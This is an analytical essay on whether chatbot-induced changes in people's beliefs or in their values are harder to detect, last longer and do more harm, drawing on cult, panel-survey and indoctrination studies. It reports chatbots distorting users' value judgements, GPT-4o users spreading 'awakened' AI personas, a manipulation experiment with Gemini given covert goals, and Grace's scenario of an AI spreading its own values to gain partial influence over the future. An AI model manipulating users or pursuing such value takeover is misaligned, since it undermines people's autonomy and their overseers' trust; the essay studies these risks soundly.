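Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations puts a limit on how often users visibly regret a changed value judgement, but doesn't show how often their judgements change. When none of n cases has some feature, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Here that is two per million, assuming the classifier would have caught every case that met its rules. If half of all affected users expressed regret in the same conversation, the true rate of changed judgements could be at most about four per million, which would make the problem very rare. If only one in a thousand did, the rate could be as high as 0.2%, about four times the rate found for reality distortion. Nobody knows which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

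Weak evidence suggests that the true number is above zero. In the separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues report unusually low approval where value-judgement distortion had actually occurred, which implies that the classifier flagged at least a few cases there. They don't say how many, and people who leave ratings may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Rarity and invisibility could both contribute to the zero, but the study doesn't show how much each does. The figures for beliefs and actions are probably too low as well, since many users who are misled never return to say what they now believe or what they did.

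### What surveys of a population can show

Researchers who study a whole population don't need to identify individual cases. Suppose a third of a town's residents wrongly believe that their hospital has closed. A single survey is enough to reveal the mistake, though not to show that a chatbot caused it. If the residents have instead come to care less about the hospital's patients, a single survey shows only how much they care now. To detect the change, researchers also need an earlier survey or a group of similar people who weren't exposed to the same influence.

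With a suitable comparison group, changes of belief and changes of value are about equally easy to detect if they are the same size relative to how much people differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.5, which is about what Rahman and colleagues found for ChatGPT, 64 people per group would do. For a difference as small as the 0.034 in Kalla's eight-week experiment on political views, it would take about 14,000. A slow change in a large population could therefore escape any study of ordinary size, whichever channel produced it.

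Researchers can also miss a change by looking only at averages. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, after the average shift had faded, people who had talked to ChatGPT or Gemini differed less from one another in how strongly they prioritized some values over others than people in the control group did. They did not come to rank their values in the same order, and part of the gap arose because differences within the control group had grown. Each group had only 50 people, so the result needs repeating.

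Comparison groups will also become harder to find as more people use chatbots, and comparing users of different chatbots may not help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in nearly the same direction, so the shift could be seen only by comparison with the control group, who had not talked to a chatbot. If every popular chatbot spread the same false belief, a researcher could still discover the error by comparing people's answers with the facts, if the belief can be checked.

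## Which kind of change lasts longer

A change can last by persisting without reinforcement, surviving correction, or passing to the next generation, and one that lasts in one of these ways may not last in the others. A woman who wrongly hears that her local hospital has closed may believe it for years if she never needs the hospital, but she will stop believing it as soon as she drives past and sees ambulances outside. A man's love of a football club can survive any number of defeats and then fade after he moves to a country where nobody follows the club.

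The experiments with AI mostly test whether a change persists without reinforcement, and only for short periods. Reductions in conspiracy belief lasted at least two months. Changes in political attitudes faded sooner. More than half of the change was gone after one month in the *Levers* experiments, and about 85% was gone after roughly ten months in the experiments that compared AI with champion debaters. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, value priorities returned to normal within one task. Nobody has followed an AI-induced change in moral judgements for longer than about two weeks. Evidence about persistence over years and generations has to come from panel surveys and from studies of cults and whole countries.

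### Beliefs that outlast a correction

People often keep using a claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still referred to the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

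One possible reason is that the correction rejects the stated cause of the fire without supplying another, so people keep relying on the only explanation they have. This fits another of Johnson and Seifert's results, that the false claim had less influence when people also learned of a different cause, such as arson. Another possibility is that people remember the claim more easily than they remember that it was wrong. Either way, a correction usually reduces the effect of a lie without eliminating it, as in Thorson's experiments about politicians.

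Self-sealing beliefs can resist correction completely. Suppose a resident is 80% sure that the council secretly plans to sell the hospital, which means odds of 4 to 1, and the council then denies it. By the rules of probability, her new odds should be

new odds = old odds × (chance of a denial if there is a plan ÷ chance of a denial if there is none)

If she thinks a denial is half as likely when there is a plan as when there isn't, her odds fall to 2 to 1 and her confidence to 67%. If she thinks a guilty council would deny it just as readily as an innocent one, she stays at 80%. If she thinks a guilty council is more likely to reply so firmly, perhaps 1.5 times as likely, the denial raises her odds to 6 to 1 and her confidence to 86%.

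So far this isn't irrational, because guilty people do deny things. But if a denial is evidence for the plan, silence must be evidence against it. Her belief is completely immune to evidence only if she can explain away silence too. Many conspiracy theories evidently aren't that immune, since GPT-4 reduced belief in them by offering facts.

### When a prophecy fails

The best-known evidence that a belief can survive a plain refutation comes from a flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife who lived near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

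No saucer came. According to the psychologists' 1956 book, *When Prophecy Fails*, Martin then received a "Christmas message" that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had been avoiding reporters began to telephone them. The book argues that committed believers who have each other's support may respond to a failed prophecy by keeping their belief and recruiting harder. It helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and try to reconcile them.

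Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time, and concluded that its main claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since the spring. A magazine printed two announcements by her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, although *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently nobody published the first.

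The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She kept teaching for decades under another name, but she did not defend the prediction or the Christmas message in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings.

The researchers had also helped produce what they reported. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead told him about everything he had lost and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that he believed again. Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message.

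Kelly has strong evidence of the recruiting and the interference, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence of what people privately believed is weaker. He found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever recanted. They stopped promoting the prophecy, and he infers from this that they gave it up, but embarrassment would explain their silence equally well. His paper also does not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance, which rests on laboratory experiments as well.

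Other groups offer little support for the book's claim. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses who recruited less after predicted dates failed. Two influential reviews, by Melton in 1985 and Dawson in 1999, concluded that religious groups often survive such failures, but groups that collapse are harder to find and study. According to Kelly, of the five groups Melton cites as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and one can't be traced.

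Little is left, then, of the idea that believers typically grow firmer when a prophecy fails. But Martin and the Laugheads did go on believing in aliens and in psychic messages from them. Kelly doesn't count this as a belief surviving refutation, since an ordinary 21 December refuted only the prediction. That is fair as a criticism of Festinger, but their continued belief matters a good deal for durability. Belief in the dated prediction seems to have lasted a few months at most, while Martin held the vaguer belief behind it, which no event could contradict, for the rest of her life.

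### How stable adults' values are

Adults' values are fairly stable. People who rate a value highly on Schwartz's questionnaires mostly do so again several years later. Pop and David found that even education tends to change values only modestly.

The most careful test of whether changes last covers a much wider range of questions. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, took 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. They compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer:

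active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is the person's answer at interview t, vₜ is whatever is influencing her at the time, and U is a fixed tendency she acquired earlier in life. In the first model, a new influence becomes part of the starting point for her next answer. In the second, it affects only one answer.

The two models predict different answers in the third interview. Someone who changed her answer between the first two interviews should repeat the new one if she really updated. If the change was temporary, or she misread the question, she is about as likely to return to her old answer as to repeat the new one. For example, 2,259 people answered three times whether a woman who becomes pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of these, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of the 257 repeated the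 new answer in the third. That is only about 18 more than the roughly 129 Kiley and Vaisey would expect if nobody had really updated.

The study found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items. The estimated share of people who changed lastingly was below 1% on most items and never above 5%. Where age made a difference, younger people usually changed more. For instance, the evidence of lasting change in whether people think most others can be trusted disappears after age 30.

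Changes were more likely to last when something outside the person sustained them. People who started going to church or meeting friends in a bar tended to continue. A change of political party was more likely to last than a change of ideology, which someone can make without telling anyone. Some people also made lasting changes in their views on gay rights, during years when the subject was constantly in the news.

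These results have limits. Most of the items concern attitudes and behaviour, so they count as mixed under the working rule. Four years is also a short part of a life. The method misses any change that moves everybody by the same amount, which is one way a very popular chatbot could affect its users. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running panels, argues that people can still change after major transitions in adult life.

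### Hard to change does not mean hard to change back

Even if values are hard to change, a value that AI has changed may not stay changed. It might persist, or it might revert once the influence stops, as a stiff spring does when released. A survey of people whom nobody had tried to influence couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because values would look equally stable in either case.

Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that adults are usually more like the spring, at least on the questions they examined, in that an influence affects v but not U. This might also be true of values. Someone who has cared about her friends for thirty years has habits, memories and a reputation that go with caring about them, and her friends stay in touch with her. If a chatbot gets her to put her career first for an evening, none of that changes. The stability of her old values is therefore a reason to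 expect the new one to fade.

The inference is safer when the change alters her surroundings. Suppose her new ambition lasts just long enough for her to accept a demanding job in another city. Her colleagues are now ambitious and her old friends are far away, so the job may sustain her ambition after the chatbot's effect has worn off.

Changed beliefs can also revert, and the fading of political attitudes after conversations with AI looks much like this. But people often have no earlier belief to return to. If a chatbot misinforms a man about a medicine he had never heard of, he will keep the false belief until he forgets it or someone corrects him. Nearly every adult already gives some weight to broad values such as achievement and benevolence, so changes to those values can revert. However, a new attachment to a particular person, group or cause may have nothing to revert to, like the belief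 about the medicine. This could be one reason why religious converts so often stay for the sake of people they have only recently met.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Governments have tried to change what whole generations believe and care about, and in a few cases researchers have measured the results years later. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7.

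A respondent counted as a committed anti-Semite if he gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. After adjusting for education and other differences, this group was still 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, of whom 3.6% did. Their average score across all seven questions was 0.35 points higher.

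People born in the 1920s also scored higher on average, but the men in this group were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered heavy losses.

The gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else was wider in places where hostility to Jews was already common. The researchers measured this earlier hostility by votes between 1890 and 1912 for parties that campaigned mainly against Jews. In the third of places that had supported those parties most, nearly 8% of respondents were committed anti-Semites about a century later, compared with just over 2% in the third that had supported them least.

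Voigtländer and Voth attribute the change to schools and the Hitler Youth rather than the mass media, because the number of radios, cinema seats and party members per head did not predict where the young became more anti-Semitic. They argue by elimination because schooling and the Hitler Youth were compulsory everywhere, which left no town without them to compare. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger as children, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these experiences from what their teachers told them. Indoctrination is still the more likely explanation, since it is hard to see why hunger would turn children against Jews mainly in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties decades earlier.

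Some of these answers are beliefs, such as that Jews have too much influence in the world. Others, such as not wanting a Jewish neighbour, are attitudes that may come from false beliefs, dislike or both. The result combines both kinds of answer, but it is still strong evidence that hostile beliefs can last, because they survived for half a century after the regime fell, in a country whose government had come to reject them.

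They also seem to have reached people who were never in a Nazi classroom. In towns where people born in the 1930s were especially extreme, those born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the towns' earlier voting would predict. An earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), reports evidence that parents passed such attitudes to their children.

### East Germans after reunification

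The division of Germany in 1945 is useful for research because it depended on where the Allied armies stood and what their governments negotiated, not on what the people of each region wanted. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002. Respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care, on a scale from "only the state" to "only private forces".

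Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, even after adjusting for income and employment. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. About three million people had left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may already have wanted the state to do more. The researchers answer that if these departures alone had caused the difference, it should have stayed constant after reunification, but it shrank.

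They estimated that the gap would almost close in another 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate. About a third of the change would come from younger generations replacing older ones, and the rest from people changing their minds. This was too optimistic, as the gap was still there in 2017 and most of the narrowing since 2002 had come from generational replacement. Even some people born after reunification favoured a larger role for the state if their parents had lived in the East.

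Wanting the state to support the unemployed is an attitude that also mixes beliefs with values. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. Someone who believes that poverty is rarely the fault of the poor may want more public support without caring more about the poor than a West German does.

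### New textbooks in China

Both German cases involved a dictatorship that controlled nearly everything. A reform in China changed much less. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new school textbooks, partly to shape students' political views. Provinces adopted the books in different years, so students of nearly the same age could have studied different material. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared these students to separate the effect of the books from that of growing up at a particular time.

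Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on democracy in China had also moved in the direction the government wanted, by about 25% of a standard deviation according to VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*. Having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of only 10% of a standard deviation.

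Trust in officials is mostly a belief about how they behave, while scepticism about markets combines beliefs and values. The evidence that the books changed behaviour was mixed. The study also provides little evidence about how long the effects last, because it surveyed people only a few years after they left school. Students at Peking University had earned their places by mastering their textbooks, so the books may have influenced them more than they influenced other teenagers.

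| | What people reported | Type | Time since the influence ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Jews have too much influence in the world | Belief | 51 and 61 years |
| Nazi Germany | Would not want a Jewish neighbour or relative | Mixed | 51 and 61 years |
| East Germany | Social conditions decide how a life turns out | Belief | 6 and 9 years |
| East Germany | The state should provide financial security | Mixed | 7 and 12 years, still visible after 27 |
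| China | Trust in government officials | Mostly belief | A few years |
| China | Scepticism about free markets | Mixed | A few years |

No row in the table shows a clear change in values. These studies show that a political system can have effects that last for decades, but not that changed values outlast changed beliefs. If anything, they show how long a belief can last when it is hard to check, such as a belief about the influence of Jews in the world.

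### What a chatbot in daily use could supply

The changes that lasted had supports that a single conversation lacks. The people who changed were often children at the time, and they heard the message repeatedly, for years, from teachers who could reward them for learning it. Their parents or neighbours often agreed with it already, and in East Germany the institutions around them made it seem normal.

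A chatbot could easily supply the repetition. Suppose a change fades by 3% a day, which is roughly what it takes for 40% to remain after a month, as in the *Levers* experiments on political attitudes. If each day's conversation adds a points, the total levels off at

a ÷ 0.03

A shift of only 0.3 points from one conversation would be hard to detect in an experiment, but daily conversations with that effect would add up to a shift of 10 points. The shift would last as long as the conversations continued, and half of it would fade in a little over three weeks once they stopped. This estimate is rough, because real effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly, and people may stop responding to an argument they have heard before. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the effects almost completely failed to accumulate, perhaps because the subject seldom came up.

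Chatbots could also influence people while they are young, since children use them too. A chatbot that helps with homework every evening has some of a teacher's authority, and more if a school has chosen the product. It can also build on what a user already thinks. The Nazi message took hold best in towns that were already hostile to Jews, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users will tend to strengthen their existing prejudices. But it can't on its own surround an adult with institutions, as East Germany did, or easily stop her friends from disagreeing with her.

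Community seems to be the support that a chatbot is least able to provide, but some evidence suggests that chatbots can help create one. In 2025, on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described a pattern she had found in public posts, mostly by GPT-4o users. These people had come to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a conscious being, often with a spiritual message. They met others online who believed the same, and they exchanged texts the chatbots had written and prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Some also campaigned for AI rights.

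If Lopez's description is right, these users had several of the supports that helped religious converts stay, including daily contact, a companion they were fond of and a group that shared their outlook. Their belief that the chatbot was conscious was hard to check because there is no agreed test for this, and users could attribute even a flat denial by the chatbot to the company's restrictions. Many also seem to have cared about the character for its own sake, so both their beliefs and their values probably changed.

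Lopez's report can't show how long any of this lasts. She read what people chose to post, so she could not measure what they had believed or cared about beforehand. She notes that many were already interested in mysticism or had a history of mental illness or heavy drug use. Some may have been playing a role. The number of people affected is unknown. Those who lost interest probably stopped posting, which would make the belief look more durable than it was. Histories of failed prophecy have a similar gap because they miss sects that collapsed.

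## Which kind of change does more harm when it succeeds

Paul marched for the hospital because of a lie, and Ben marched because he had come to care more about the patients, but each added one person to the crowd. When a false belief and a changed value lead to the same act, the act does the same harm. If one kind of change is worse, it must be because it makes people go further or keep going for longer.

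### The case that changed values are worse

One argument that changed values are worse depends on what happens once somebody points out the harm:

- A deceived person still wants good outcomes, so she would welcome the truth, stop, and try to repair the damage.
- A person with new final values judges everything by them, including any proposal to restore her old ones.
- She will therefore resist attempts to change her back.
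- So a changed value removes a means of repair that a false belief leaves in place, the person's own wish to put things right.

The resistance could be fierce for some values. Katsafanas (2019) argues in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* that fanatics have to treat their sacred values as unquestionable because their psychological unity depends on it. A fanatic might take even a polite question about them as a threat.

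But the deceived person's goodwill helps only if she learns the truth in time. The Xhosa believers still loved their cattle when the prophecy failed, but they had already killed them. She also has to believe the correction. If a chatbot has persuaded her that doctors, journalists and her own family are part of a plot, she may want the truth as much as anyone does and still reject it from everyone who could tell her.

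Some people may not want the truth that much. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay from early 2026, cites a survey in which 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. In another study, about a fifth of people in Western countries tended to disagree that beliefs should change to fit the evidence.

Users' ratings of their conversations with Claude are only weak evidence against the argument. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people who had apparently acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied, while some who had acted on distorted value judgements made comments such as "you made me do stupid things". But Sharma and colleagues used regret as one sign of a distorted value judgement, and users who still believe a lie have not yet been corrected, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether they would welcome a correction.

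The premise about resistance is also too strong, because people can dislike their own values. The fanaticism essay suggests that people with traits such as sadism or psychopathy often wish they didn't have them, while ideological fanatics more often approve of what they want. If an AI makes a man care more about status but leaves him wishing he cared less, he may ask his friends for help. The argument is strongest when the influence has also changed which values the person wants to have.

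### The case that changed beliefs are worse

False beliefs can lead even people with decent values to violence, as those spread by hate radio in Rwanda may have done. Someone using AI to incite a massacre might therefore need only a convincing story about a threat to people's children, without having to make anyone cruel first. Such a story could spread within days.

The best historical support for this comes from Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). By the estimates he cites, organised campaigns against civilians have killed between 80 and 200 million people since the start of the twentieth century, while 34 million soldiers died in that century's battles. Few of the killers were insane, and armies and secret police forces sometimes tried hard to keep sadists out. He argues that mass killing depends less on extraordinary goals or hatreds than on familiar ideas about war,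 crime and security, which political "hardliners" reinterpret until civilians seem legitimate targets.

He identifies six such ideas. The table sorts them by the definitions used here.

| What hardliners claim | How it changes the choice | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| The civilians are a threat | Killing them seems to prevent something terrible | Belief |
| They are guilty of serious crimes | Killing them seems to be a just punishment | Belief |
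| They do not belong to our community | Their deaths seem to matter less | Mixed |
| Killing them is dutiful and tough | Killing seems admirable in itself | Value |
| Killing them will bring great benefits | The reward seems larger | Belief |
| There is no alternative | Milder ways to the same end seem useless | Belief |

Some of these campaigns were also mistakes by the killers' own standards. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it very weak when Germany invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the army massacred Maya communities to defeat a guerrilla movement, and many Maya responded by joining it. Even a ruler who cared only about staying in power would have had good reason to avoid both policies if he had understood their effects. Bad values alone therefore don't explain them very well.

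Other scholars doubt that ideas matter so much. They think people kill to keep power, to win wars or because their comrades expect it, and that the story about a threat is an excuse. Leader Maynard replies that these pressures are common while mass killing is not, so something else must help explain why it happens when it does. That is a good reason to think ideas matter, but it doesn't show that the beliefs came first. People may believe a minority is dangerous because they already hate it.

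A false belief may also stop doing harm once the facts come out, whereas a changed value would not. But the facts may come out too late to prevent great harm. The genocide in Rwanda, for example, took less than four months.

Decent values also limit what a lie can do. A deceived person who still cares about her neighbours will look for a way to stop the supposed plot without killing them, which may be why hardliners insist that no such way exists. Someone who has stopped caring about his neighbours does not need a lie to kill them. He may do it for a small gain, like the men in Rwanda who killed for cows, and he can do it again whenever he stands to gain.

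### Two nurses

Suppose two nurses, Ruth and Clare, each give the same drug to four patients a day. A chatbot has convinced Ruth that a higher dose is safe, when it seriously harms one patient in ten, so she harms an average of 0.4 patients a day. Clare knows the right dose, but her conversations with a chatbot have left her indifferent to whether patients get better. She wants to keep her job, so she does most of her work properly and skips only the checks that nobody will notice she skipped. She harms one patient every 20 working days, or 0.05 a day.

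Ruth stops at once when a pharmacist shows her the evidence, and she helps trace the patients. The same evidence makes no difference to Clare, who carries on until somebody catches her or she leaves.

| Working days before someone corrects Ruth | Patients Ruth harms | Working days Clare takes to harm as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 | 400 |
| 500 | 200 | 4,000 |

If the pharmacist notices what Ruth is doing within a week, Clare's total harm passes Ruth's after about two months. If nobody notices for 500 working days, Clare would need about 18 years to catch up. The daily rates are invented, but Ruth's is set higher because she doesn't know she should hold back, while Clare hides what she does and limits it to what she can get away with.

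Suppose there are a thousand nurses like Ruth and a thousand like Clare. The Ruths harm 400 patients a day, but they all make the same mistake with the same drug. Someone who studies the hospital records has a good chance of spotting the pattern, and one warning could reach every nurse. The Clares harm 50 patients a day in a thousand different ways, and no warning would help. If the Clares all work in the same few hospitals, they will probably do much more harm than that, because a careless nurse's mistakes are often discovered only when a colleague cares enough to report them. A shared false belief weakens this check too, since a colleague who also thinks the dose is safe won't question it. But the Ruths can still see that their patients are getting sicker, and they want to know why.

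Power makes both women more dangerous. If Ruth sets the dose for a whole country, her mistake could harm thousands of people in a week. Her staff may also be afraid to contradict her, and she may dismiss critics who she sincerely thinks are putting patients at risk. If Clare runs the health service, she no longer has to fear for her job, and that fear was her main restraint. She can stop collecting the records that would expose her and appoint people who care as little as she does. A false belief therefore seems worse when it leads quickly to severe and irreversible acts, while a changed value seems worse when the person has years to act and the power to stop others from interfering.

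### Final values in the long term

Better information would protect Ruth's patients but not Clare's, and a nurse who wanted her patients to suffer would become more dangerous with it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* applies similar reasoning to the far future. Most deaths today come from disease, accidents and other causes that nobody intends, and technology has already made many of them rarer. A civilisation with nearly complete control over its surroundings would have few such deaths, and what happened there would depend mainly on what its most powerful members wanted as ends in themselves.

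Highly capable AI could give a small group that kind of control and let it rule permanently. If the group wanted something terrible, an AI that served it faithfully would not protect anyone. It might not help much to have the AI serve what its users would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, because a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt.

For this reason, the essay focuses on people's final preferences rather than on political systems such as dictatorship. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The essay attributes 69% of deaths from large episodes of mass violence since 1800, about 174 million, to fanatical actors, and judges fanaticism to be a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. It notes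 that its authors are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications.

The figures are strong evidence that fanatics are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that their final values are the reason. People can be certain of their beliefs as well as their values, and calling a group evil usually involves claims about what its members have done or are planning. A Nazi who learned that there was no Jewish conspiracy might have lost much of his reason to kill, or might have hated Jews just as much as before, and we can't tell which from a death toll. Frank Chouraqui proposes that fanaticism is a certain understanding of what beliefs and values are, rather than a particular set of them. If so, a change in either beliefs or values could make a person a fanatic.

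The essay also leaves out unintended deaths, which include some of the worst consequences of false beliefs. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed about 30 million people, about a sixth as many as all the fanatical violence the essay counts. The essay excludes the famine because it resulted from "delusional agricultural theories" and not from a wish to kill. That is reasonable in a study of what people intend, but it means the 69% doesn't show whether beliefs or values have done more harm.

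People can also disagree about what counts as fanatical. In the comments on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist raised the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million Indonesians with American encouragement. The sociologist argued that worldviews that seem rational and benevolent to their holders can also lead to mass killing. A co-author of the essay replied that the cause was fanatical anti-communism. That may be true, but if taking part in a massacre counts as a sign of fanaticism, then the claim that fanatics commit most massacres is partly true by definition.

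### A survey on eternal punishment

The same researchers surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to try to find out how many people want others to suffer forever. Of the 3,082 people surveyed, they analysed the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

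To count as a serious supporter, a person had to agree with this, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

The researchers warn against taking these numbers at face value. The samples came from online panels that are not representative of each country's population, and people often answer abstract questions carelessly. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents met the inclusion criteria. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and fewer than 11% met the whole standard.

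Even a consistent answer may depend on a belief. One person may want hell because he thinks God requires it, another because she thinks the threat would prevent murders, and a third because he thinks evil people freely chose to be evil. The essay rejects retribution partly on the grounds that people don't have that kind of free will, so its own position evidently depends in part on a belief. The survey did not test whether people want the suffering for its own sake, which it could have done by asking whether they would still want it if it deterred nobody, no god required it and the people punished could not have acted otherwise.

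Religion probably isn't the whole explanation, since support was as high in largely non-religious China as in Turkey and Saudi Arabia. People who scored higher on a measure of sadism were somewhat more likely to want hell (correlation of 0.25), which suggests a final value contributes to some of the answers.

The long-term argument doesn't depend on these percentages, but it does assume that powerful people will get rid of their false beliefs more easily than their bad values. That is plausible for a ruler who wants the truth and has very capable AI advisers. But the essay describes regimes that reasoned well about weapons and badly about almost everything else. An AI that tells its user what he wants to hear would make it easier to keep reasoning that way, and a ruler who relied on one could stay as wrong as Ruth indefinitely.

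### Gradual changes across a population

An AI system could change a society's values without serving a tyrant. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (Grace, 2024) describes an AI with unusual values that is not capable enough to take over the world. It could still spread those values by making videos, inventing slang or, if it talked to billions of people every day, quietly taking its values for granted. Grace's deliberately silly example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X and designs an appealing logo that includes them.

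She argues that such an AI might do better by seeking partial influence than by hiding its aims and trying to seize power later. An AI that gained 1% of the world might expect to shape about 1% of the future, which it could value more than a very small chance of shaping all of it. If so, people might see many attempts to change human values before any AI could take over. At worst, they could lose everything they now value even if no AI ever took over.

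This would do a different kind of harm from the nurses' mistakes. Each person might change only slightly, without any identifiable victim or single act to regret. The people who would have objected would be changing too, and no event would prove them wrong, as one might if they had come to share a false belief.

But Grace limits her claim to "superficial" values, meaning what people want as a means to something else or because of their circumstances. Many such changes happen through changed beliefs. If an AI implies that successful people all admire a certain style, a user may adopt it because she wants to be successful, and drop it when she finds out they don't. Grace also doesn't think the result has to be bad. If people enjoy talking to each other and an AI gradually changes their symbols to suit its own tastes, both may be better off. She says she has not thought the idea through at length.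 Her argument is a good reason to watch for slow changes, but it is not yet evidence that they would reach anyone's final values.

### How each kind of change leads to the other

Acting on a false belief can give people new loyalties, as it did when Ben campaigned with the patients because of a lie about the council. The comparison so far leaves this out because it treats each change as fixed once the conversation ends. Acting on a false belief can also make it harder to give up. If a man joins a militia because of a lie and kills someone, accepting the truth would mean admitting that he murdered an innocent person. This gives him a strong reason to keep believing the lie, which he did not have when he first heard it.

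Ordinary ambitions can have a similar effect. The fanaticism essay suggests that some Nazi party members began with fairly moderate prejudices and expressed more extreme ones because doing so helped their careers and dissent was dangerous. They may gradually have come to believe what they were saying because it was uncomfortable to say things they did not believe.

Values also affect which claims people accept. The essay cites research finding that fake news made up only 0.15% of what Americans read and watched, and argues that people mostly hold false beliefs because they want to, often out of loyalty to their own side or hostility to another. Values have this effect partly because people who care about a group spend more time with its members and hear more of what they say. They may also apply a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence. If a chatbot made someone more loyal to his party without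 making any factual claims, he might still pick up a dozen false beliefs from other sources over the following year.

Sharma and colleagues warn that such effects can compound. Someone who acts on a false belief or on a value that isn't really her own ends up in situations that reflect it, which then influence what she does next. This makes it hard to say how much harm either kind of change does alone, because the harm from a lie includes what people later do based on values they adopted because of it.

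The two nurses could come to resemble each other in this way. If nobody corrects Ruth for 500 days, she will have harmed about 200 patients. Her reputation and peace of mind will then depend on the dose being safe, so she might start to avoid the pharmacist. Clare may find it easier to ignore her patients if she decides that most of them exaggerate their pain. A doctor could show her that the pain is real, but she would still have no reason of her own to come when her patients called.

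## Whether current safeguards protect beliefs or values

AI companies and governments have begun to guard against manipulation by chatbots, using tests, laws and warnings to users. Some of these safeguards check facts, which would help a nurse like Ruth but not one like Clare. Others don't depend on checking facts, so they might limit changes in values too.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

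Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's "belief or behaviour". The definition leaves out values, but the researchers still partly measure them by counting a changed preference as a changed belief.

Their 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States or India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or make things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their answer, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the charities,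 funds and supplements were fictitious.

The chatbot did best on investments, where both versions changed more answers than the cards did and got more people to invest their bonus. On policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Because the cards were one-sided too, these results measure only what the chatbot added to ordinary written persuasion. The health cards may also have been more convincing than the other cards because they were presented as reviews from a focus group.

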